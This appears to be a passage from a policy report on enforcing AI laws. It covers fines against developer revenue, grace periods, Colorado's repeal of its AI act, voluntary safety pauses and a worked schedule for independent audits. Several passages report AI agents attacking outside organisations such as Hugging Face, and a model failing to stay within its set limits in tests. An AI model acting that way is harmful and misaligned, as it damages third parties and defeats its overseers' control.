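A bar on training would be the hardest for regulators to use. They would need access to the developer's data centres or its cloud provider's records, and a developer with computers in several countries could move the work to another country. Existing law may not cover training either. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the AI Act's rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the European market. According to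 the article, companies will probably contest even that reading. A bar on training is still worth having to enforce the duty to prevent theft and any duty to prevent loss of control during training.

### What a fine amounts to

Section 22757.15 of California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins report the same two limits for Illinois.

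How much these sums matter to a developer depends on its revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $47 billion, which is about $129 million a day, or $89,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in revenue at $47 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, maximum fine | 30 million won (about $22,500) | 15 seconds |
| California, each violation; New York and Illinois, first violation | Up to $1 million | 11 minutes |
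| New York and Illinois, later violations | Up to $3 million | 34 minutes |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |
| AI Act, banned practices | Up to 7% of annual turnover | 26 days |

A fine set as a percentage of annual turnover equals the same number of days' revenue for any large firm. At 3%, that is 10.95 days. For general-purpose models, the European ceiling is 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover below €500 million can be fined more than that many days' revenue unless a special limit for smaller firms applies. A fixed fine equals a shorter period of revenue as the developer grows. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's revenue rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which would cut the eleven minutes to eight.

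Comparisons like these make fines look lighter than they are, because a firm's profit is smaller than its revenue. A firm that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit would lose 30% of a year's profit to a fine of 3% of revenue. A firm that loses money would have to pay out of its investors' capital. Even so, a $1 million fine is unlikely to trouble a company that takes in $129 million a day.

Amendments cut California's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original sums would have been small relative to a large developer's revenue, since Anthropic was earning $10 million in less than two hours at its rate in May.

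A fine deters a developer from delaying only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the delay would save. If the attorney general sues over half of all missed deadlines and always wins the maximum, a $1 million fine deters only delays that save less than $500,000. A large developer could easily save more than that by putting off a thorough audit. California's text also leaves open whether a document that is a year late counts as one violation or several. If it counts as one, a developer that has already missed the deadline has no financial reason to publish soon afterward.

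New York imposes a daily penalty for one violation. A developer that does not file its disclosures owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A daily penalty is the right form, but a developer that filed nothing for a whole year would owe only $365,000.

The federal proposals set larger fines, but even $1 million a day seems too little to stop the largest companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. Biometric Update argues that it would probably be enough. For Anthropic in May 2026, however, the fine would have been less than 1% of each day's revenue, and it would have taken almost four years to reach 3% of a year's revenue. The same bill's bar on deployment would matter far more.

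To keep pace with the industry, a daily penalty should be set as a share of revenue. At 2% of average daily revenue, a developer of Anthropic's size would owe about $2.6 million a day, or $77 million for a month's delay. The share could start lower and rise each month, so that a developer only a few days late would owe less. South Korea's privacy law has another useful adjustment, which rewards companies for work done before anything goes wrong. The Korea Times' *Korea to introduce strengthened penalties for large-scale data leaks* (2026) reports that the top fine rose in September from 3% to 10% of sales, but that the regulator can reduce it by up to 40% for a company that has invested in protection.

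### Grace periods

The European Union's one-year grace period for providers of general-purpose models ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce their duties and impose fines, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports.

The case for such a year is that both companies and officials have to learn a new law, and companies ask franker questions when an honest answer can't cost them money. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision during the year as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw it from their side.

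The AI Office began sending formal requests for information soon after the year ended. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks about compliance.

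That second group shows how much was left undone when the grace period ended. A provider can write the summary without waiting for a standards body or an auditor, yet more than 30 companies had not published one a year after the duty began. Some may have had older models, which have until August 2027, and a request does not prove a breach. But the AI Office had to spend its first weeks with enforcement powers gathering information that it could have had from a short compulsory report in the spring.

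Punto Informatico reported that in October the AI Office also asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations. If answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Accounts of its work up to early December mention questions but no fines. After four months, it is too soon to call enforcement weak, because an authority that fined a company before collecting evidence would probably lose in court.

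Another part of the Act, the ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, had no grace period. It began to apply on schedule on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until January. The same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. Companies had known the final text for only about five months, but they could comply by withdrawing a product, whereas a risk-management system takes time to build.

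**South Korea's grace period has no fixed end.** Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US International Trade Administration guide for exporters, the Korean science ministry will generally not investigate or impose fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Meanwhile, a help desk answers companies' questions.

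심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business praised the decision to put guidance ahead of punishment in the first year. Min is much more critical in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, written in 2025 about the draft rules. He pointed out that the ministry itself expected the delay to have the same effect as a regulatory moratorium. Even after the delay ends, the highest fine will be 30 million won. He thought any serious oversight of AI in Korea would have to come from privacy law, and the higher fines for data leaks a year later fit that prediction.

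The guidance has not removed the confusion either. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about the duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI. Companies were also still unsure which systems count as "high-impact", the category with the heaviest duties. 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reports that only about ten had asked the ministry to classify a system. The ministry hopes to finish clearer guidelines in January 2027, the earliest month the grace period could end, but may take until the middle of the year. If it keeps to the shortest grace period, companies may have only days to study the guidelines before the fines begin. If it waits, companies will learn that the end of the grace period depends on when the ministry finishes its guidelines.

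The exception for serious harm is worth copying, but the suspension of investigations is not, because a regulator that cannot investigate for a year learns little about how companies are doing. A better clause would suspend fines for a fixed period, let the regulator keep asking questions, and require a short report from each company halfway through. It should also settle whether the regulator can later fine a company for a breach that began during the grace period and never stopped. Otherwise the company's lawyers will argue that the breach counts only from the date fines begin.

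### When the legislature gives way

When a legislature postpones a duty, a firm that had done nothing to comply is no longer in breach and in effect escapes punishment. If a regulator simply never fines anyone, the duty remains, and a later official may take it more seriously. The European Union's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, and Colorado went further.

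The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 was among the first broad US state laws on AI. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite what he called "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

| Date | What happened | When the duties were to begin |
|---|---|---|
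| May 2024 | Polis signed the act | 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signed a postponement | 30 June 2026 |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement | Uncertain |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signed a law replacing the act | 1 January 2027, with narrower duties |

Polis had called a special session in August 2025 to amend the act, but lawmakers could not agree on the changes and moved the date instead. Lawyers at Reed Smith, quoted by HR Dive, observed that this gave lawmakers another chance to amend the act in 2026. The postponement therefore gave opponents five more months to change the law, rather than giving firms extra time to prepare, and firms did not have to show any progress.

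xAI challenged the Colorado AI Act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to Enterprise DNA. The legislature then repealed the act about six weeks before its new effective date, so the 2024 version never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments were all removed. The new law mainly requires disclosures and gives consumers certain rights.

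Even the third date is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the date as 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. LawFuel adds that enforcement depends on rules from the state's attorney general, whose work a court order had put on hold. LawFuel advises companies to assume the date will hold.

A firm that followed such advice in 2024 gained little from it. Tech Jack Solutions' *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law* describes compliance programmes built for the old act as now "over-engineered". This is one compliance site's judgement, and good figures on what firms spent are lacking. Some of the work will still be useful, because European rules require similar risk management and ordinary discrimination law still applies. But a competitor that waited avoided the expense and broke no law. Under the incentive model's example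 figures, firms stop preparing once they think the chance of a general postponement is above one in five, and anyone who watched Colorado would now put it higher.

None of this means that lawmakers were wrong to reconsider. An act can be badly designed, and a legislature that discovers this before the start date should be free to repair it. The damage comes from treating firms that prepared and firms that did not exactly alike. A law can soften this in advance:

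> If this duty is postponed, every developer must still publish, by the original date, a list of the steps it has completed. A developer that complied by the original date does not have to do any further work under any amended version of this duty until one year after the new date.

A later legislature could repeal this clause too, but it would have to do so openly, and the firms that had prepared for the deadline would have a reason to object. At present, once those firms suspect a delay is coming, they have good reason to join the calls for it.

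### Deadlines that developers set for themselves

Because no regulator can fine a developer for missing a voluntary deadline, these deadlines make it easier to see what else motivates developers. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

The deadline had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the days before the summit or as it opened. By March METR counted twelve companies with a framework, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. Those eight included Samsung and Mistral AI, which is based in France, the summit's host country. xAI published a draft on the opening day and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline too, and finished in August.

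The companies that missed the deadline faced no formal penalty. The commitments named no body to check compliance and set no consequence for lateness, so the only result was some bad press for the few companies that journalists follow closely. Governments later adopted parts of the commitments. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for violating either duty. The European code of practice, which Mistral has signed, asks developers of the most capable models to write a framework.

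Publishing a document takes little effort, however. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023, but in February 2026 it stopped promising to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that no developer acting alone could achieve some of the protections Anthropic had promised for more capable models.

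Critics saw the change as removing the one provision that could have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. The newsletter *Transformer* headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, and it would be odd to want the most careful developer to drop out. But the new condition is weakest in a close race, when it matters most, because no developer has a significant lead and so none has to stop. Each company also judges for itself how close the race is.

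A few months later, OpenAI did stop some of its work, three times. After its agents attacked an outside company during a test, it put a two-week pause on the *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents, it announced a wider pause covering other training and testing of its most capable models and their use with outside tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests.

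OpenAI could do this because its own systems had misbehaved in ways that outsiders could confirm, so it no longer had to argue about a forecast. It also controlled the computers and needed no court's permission, so it could act within days. The disruption was bearable too. The August pause was short, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since early September, so customers still had a recent model when OpenAI shelved its successor.

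Outside pressure probably helped too, although nobody can say how much. A US senator had opened an inquiry, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly called for the whole industry to slow down, which OpenAI agreed with. Anthropic had also suspended some riskier training for several weeks in August. But competition continued. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, and OpenAI still held its own back. A developer can evidently withstand a delay of some weeks in a close race, but that doesn't show it could withstand a year's delay, and Anthropic's reasoning was mainly about long pauses.

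OpenAI also left itself as the only judge of when it was safe to resume training. The Associated Press reported that the company would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards. A legal bar on release can keep most of what made these pauses bearable if it is triggered by a documented failure, leaves existing models on sale and binds competitors in the same position. The decision to restart should then belong to someone who gains nothing from the launch, rather than to the developer.

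## A worked schedule for independent audits of frontier developers

Three American texts from 2026 deal with audits by independent auditors, who gain nothing from a launch. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors. In the White House accord, six companies promise to use independent auditors.

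| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Large frontier developers | Anyone who sells or conducts AI audits that check compliance with state law | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| Duty | Hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with the act's framework and reporting rules | Register with the state and follow rules on independence and reports | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
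| Date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, if later | 1 January 2029 | None |
| Exemptions | Smaller developers; developers that follow an equivalent federal rule | Accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reports | None |
| Lateness | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; no extensions | Unregistered auditors may not work | No consequence |

### What the three texts leave open

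From 1 January 2028, the Illinois act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor and to publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, but it sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. A developer could sign a contract on 31 December 2028, receive the report late in 2029 and argue that it had complied. The duty to have a safety framework, which the auditor must check, begins the same day as the audit duty, so an auditor working in the first weeks of 2028 would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine.

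The Illinois act sets something close to a default consequence for failing to file a disclosure statement, which lists a large developer's business names, addresses, main owners and contacts. From 1 January 2027, a large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer without an audit can still operate until the attorney general sues.

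The federal exemption is better drafted. Illinois's emergency management agency must name any federal law, regulation or guidance that requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule violates the Illinois act. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because none of its four commitments covers incident reports.

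AB 1405 does not require any developer to have an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the act, the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day no unregistered person may conduct a covered audit. If officials open the register on the last permitted day, every auditor in California will be unregistered when the ban begins. If they open it late, no one can lawfully do the work, because the ban applies whether or not the register exists. A clause protects audits required by laws that take effect earlier, which limits the damage, but a three-month gap between the two dates would have avoided the problem. Earlier drafts set both dates in 2027, and the legislature moved them by two years without separating them.

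The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord. The signatories promise that outside auditors or evaluators will assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The signatories do not promise to publish the results, and they set no date for the first audit or interval between audits.

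Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, warns that the signatories' plan to set standards together could raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Having a public body write the standards would avoid much of that risk and prevent companies from setting the tests that their own controls must pass.

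### Who could do the audits

No one seems to have published a count of the teams able to audit a frontier developer. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, told colleagues that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. This assurance was enough to keep the audit in the bill, but it does not show how many audits these firms could finish in a year. In the spring of 2026, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 date left about a year and a half to build the expertise.

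Accounting firms know how to test a company's controls and report on them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, already requires outside audits, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) places the Illinois audit requirement in the same trend. But Illinois also requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers. California's act sensibly excludes anyone who held a responsible role in the audited work during the previous twelve months, but this further reduces the supply of eligible auditors.

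Agreed standards are scarce too. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California requires recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications. A second Californian law, SB 813, may help. According to the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, it creates a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises independent verification organisations and convenes working groups on safety standards. The state has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, to take its first steps in selecting these organisations, according to the official digest carried in GovBuddy's *SB 813*.

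In 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR also had to use a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor if the payment does not depend on the result, so free access of this kind might be lawful there. But an auditor that relies on a developer's goodwill for its tools is in a weak position, so the law should require the developer to supply them.

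Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of that objection. The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem, because people cannot become experienced auditors in a few months, however much money is spent on training them.

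### The schedule

The schedule below is illustrative. No legislature has proposed it, and its dates and percentages are judgements. It keeps Illinois's definition of a large frontier developer and adds the parts that Illinois left out.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's work | The regulator publishes an auditing standard by 1 July 2027 and a list of accredited auditors by 1 October 2027. If it is late, every developer's first deadline moves by the same number of days. | Developers need time to book an auditor and should not pay for officials' delays. |
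| Staged limits | By 31 December 2028, each developer publishes an auditor's report on whether it follows its safety framework. The 2029 report adds the auditor's own tests of released models, and the 2030 report adds models used only in-house. | Auditors can learn how each developer works before they take on the harder tests. |
| Queue | Accredited auditors first take any developer whose model has met the capability trigger, then the others in the order in which they asked. | Developers gain by booking early, and the most dangerous models do not wait. |
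| Capability trigger | If an outside evaluator cannot rule out that a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, an accredited auditor checks the controls against theft and misuse within 90 days. The developer may not release the model or put it into general internal use until the auditor confirms that they work. | A dangerous model may arrive before the calendar date. |
| Progress reports | Each developer reports on four milestones every quarter until it publishes its first audit, and announces any miss within five working days. | Illinois already asks developers for a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, so the two can go together. |
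| Extension | A developer that meets five conditions gets up to six months, renewable once on fresh evidence. It may not introduce a new model in that time until an independent reviewer has checked its controls against theft and against help with weapons. | Honest effort can fail when auditors are scarce, but the public still needs some protection. |
| Exemption | A model used only on a classified government network is exempt until 31 December 2029 if no accredited auditor has the necessary clearance. The regulator publishes the number of exempt models. | Two years should be enough to clear one team, and the expiry date makes lawmakers look again. |
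| Longstop date | Every developer publishes its first report by 31 December 2029. If there is no auditing standard by then, auditors use the regulator's draft or, failing that, the developer's own framework. | Neither a slow regulator nor repeated extensions can postpone the duty for ever. |
| Default consequence | From the day after a missed deadline, the developer may not introduce a new model and owes 2% of its average daily revenue for each day until it publishes. | The ban hurts a developer with a launch planned, and the daily penalty hurts one without. |

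Someone outside the company can check each of the four milestones: a signed contract or three dated refusals by 31 March 2028, access for the auditor within two weeks of the start, completed tests within four months, and a draft report within five.

To get an extension, a developer must show that:

1. it asked at least three accredited auditors, on normal commercial terms, by 31 March 2028, because a later start may have caused its difficulty;
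2. the delay comes from an auditor, the regulator or a security clearance, because more time should not reward a developer's own delay;
3. it met every milestone within its control or caught up within 30 days, because one small mistake does not prove idleness;
4. it holds a contract with an accredited auditor that gives a completion date, because the regulator needs to know how long the extension must last;
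5. it applied by 30 September 2028, or within two weeks of a later problem, because the regulator needs time to decide before the deadline.

### Twelve developers and ten audits

Suppose twelve developers need audits in 2028 and no model has met the capability trigger. Five accredited teams each take six months per audit, so they can finish ten in a year. From January to June, the teams audit the five developers that asked earliest, and from July to December they audit the next five.

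Two developers are left, K and L. Developer K asked three auditors in early March. All three refused, and it booked a team for January 2029. Developer L first asked in August and booked a different team, also for January 2029. Both reports arrive on 30 June 2029.

K meets the conditions and gets a six-month extension. It pays for an independent check of its most important controls and cannot introduce a new model until that check is done. L gets no extension. If its revenue is $1 billion a year, it owes about $55,000 a day, or $9.9 million by the end of June, and it introduces no new model for six months. The delay also exposes the public to risk, because both companies' existing models stay in use for six months without a full audit.

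A purely fixed schedule with the same penalty would treat K and L alike, although K had done everything it could. Without a queue, the ten places might also go to the developers willing to pay most. A smaller developer that had booked early could then lose its place to a richer one that had not, and pay both higher fees and penalties because of the shortage.

The extension solves the first year's problem but not a lasting shortage. If twelve developers need an audit every year and the teams can still finish only ten, the backlog grows:

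| Reports due at the end of | On time | Late | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10 | 2 | 6 months |
| 2029 | 8 | 4 | 6 months |
| 2030 | 6 | 6 | 12 months |

By the third year, half the developers would need extensions, and one would need the longest that the schedule allows. The 2029 tests could make matters worse. If they lengthen each audit by a quarter, five teams can finish only eight a year. The schedule therefore needs one more clause:

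> If accredited auditors cannot audit every developer in a year, the regulator shall excuse the developers with the fewest failures in their last audit. No developer may be excused two years in a row, and a developer whose model has met the capability trigger may not be excused at all.

The backlog would disappear if K's and L's late reports included the 2029 tests and counted for both years. The regulator would excuse two developers each year if auditors could complete ten audits, and four if they could complete only eight. Excusing developers with good reports gives them a reason to do well in the audit, but a control that fails just after a good report could go unnoticed for almost two years. More auditors would be a better solution, and the regulator should publish the number of available teams each year so that lawmakers can see whether the supply is growing.

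### One missed milestone

A diligent developer with revenue of $5 billion begins its audit on 1 July 2028. It must give the auditor access to its models by 15 July, but it cannot give an outsider access to one of its computer clusters without exposing customers' data. The developer tells the regulator within five days and solves the problem on 12 August, four weeks late.

After a first miss, the regulator visits and asks for a recovery plan. The developer pays the auditor $400,000 for extra testers, who make up three of the four lost weeks. The month between the draft and the deadline covers the remaining week, and the report comes out on 31 December. The developer bears the whole cost, which is fair because the cluster was its responsibility.

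Under a fixed schedule with no milestones, nobody outside the audit would have known about the problem in July. If the developer had done nothing, its report would have been four weeks late, with penalties of about $7.7 million at the same daily rate, so it would probably have hired the testers anyway. The milestone therefore changes little for a diligent developer, except that the developer has to explain itself to an official. It matters more for a developer that would have let the delay continue, and when penalties are low. In Illinois, a first missed deadline with a 50% chance of a lawsuit would cost an expected $500,000 at most, barely more than the testers.

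Suppose the auditor's lead tester falls ill in October and the work needs six more weeks. The developer can still get an extension because it had caught up after 28 days, within the 30-day allowance, and the public waits six more weeks for the report. Under the fixed schedule, the developer would owe about $11.5 million for the auditor's delay. It would owe the same amount if the conditions for an extension demanded a perfect record, because of its minor fault in July.

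### A dangerous model nine months early

On 31 March 2028, nine months before the first calendar deadline, an outside evaluator tests a developer's new model the day before its planned release and cannot rule out that it meets the capability trigger.

All five teams are busy. The queue rule lets the regulator reassign one of them on 14 April, and that team spends six weeks checking the controls against theft and misuse. The team finds that the controls work, and the developer releases the model on 26 May, eight weeks late. If the model would have earned $20 million a week, the developer loses $160 million, less whatever customers spend on its older models instead.

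The interruption also affects an unrelated company. The team finishes the interrupted audit in mid-August instead of the end of June, still well before the deadline, but its next audit then ends in February 2029, six weeks late. That developer gets an extension because the delay was not its fault, but it may have to pay for a review before it can launch anything new. The developer whose dangerous model caused the interruption should pay for that review instead.

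Under a purely fixed schedule, the developer could release the model on 1 April and have no audit until the end of December. The delay would not hurt the developer, but it would expose the public for nine months to the risks of a model whose controls nobody outside the company had checked. A careful developer might hold the model back anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, but the law would not require it.

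Whether an eight-week delay is worth $160 million depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Illinois counts property damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. On property damage alone, the check would have to reduce the chance of a $1 billion loss by 16 percentage points to justify the delay. For a $50 billion loss, about a third of a percentage point would be enough. The trigger should therefore cover only capabilities that could do damage on the larger scale. Even then there will be false alarms, because doubt is enough to trigger the check, and the developer pays for those too. A reserve team, paid for by all the large developers, could start at once, which would shorten the wait by two weeks and spare the unrelated company.

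### Checklist for reviewing an AI schedule

The questions below apply to any AI compliance schedule, whether or not it concerns audits.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| What must exist on the deadline? | The firm must have hired or started something, but nothing has to be finished. |
| Who controls the event that starts the duty? | The firm can delay the event or interpret it in its own favour. |
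| Do officials have earlier deadlines for the work that firms depend on? | A register opens on the same day that unregistered firms must stop. |
| Can suppliers do the work in the first year, and again in the third? | Nobody has counted the suppliers. |
| Could an idle firm get an extension? | The conditions ask why the firm is late, but not what it did on time. |
| When would the regulator first hear of a problem? | On the day of the deadline. |
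| When does each exemption end, and who counts its users? | It has no end date and no register. |
| What is the latest possible date? | It depends on renewals without limit, or on a document that may never appear. |
| What happens the next day if no official acts? | Nothing. |
| Does missing the deadline cost more than meeting it? | The likely fine is smaller than the saving from delay. |
| Who pays when a firm is late through no fault of its own? | A competitor or the public does, and the law offers them no protection. |
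| What do prepared firms get if lawmakers postpone the date? | The same as firms that did nothing. |
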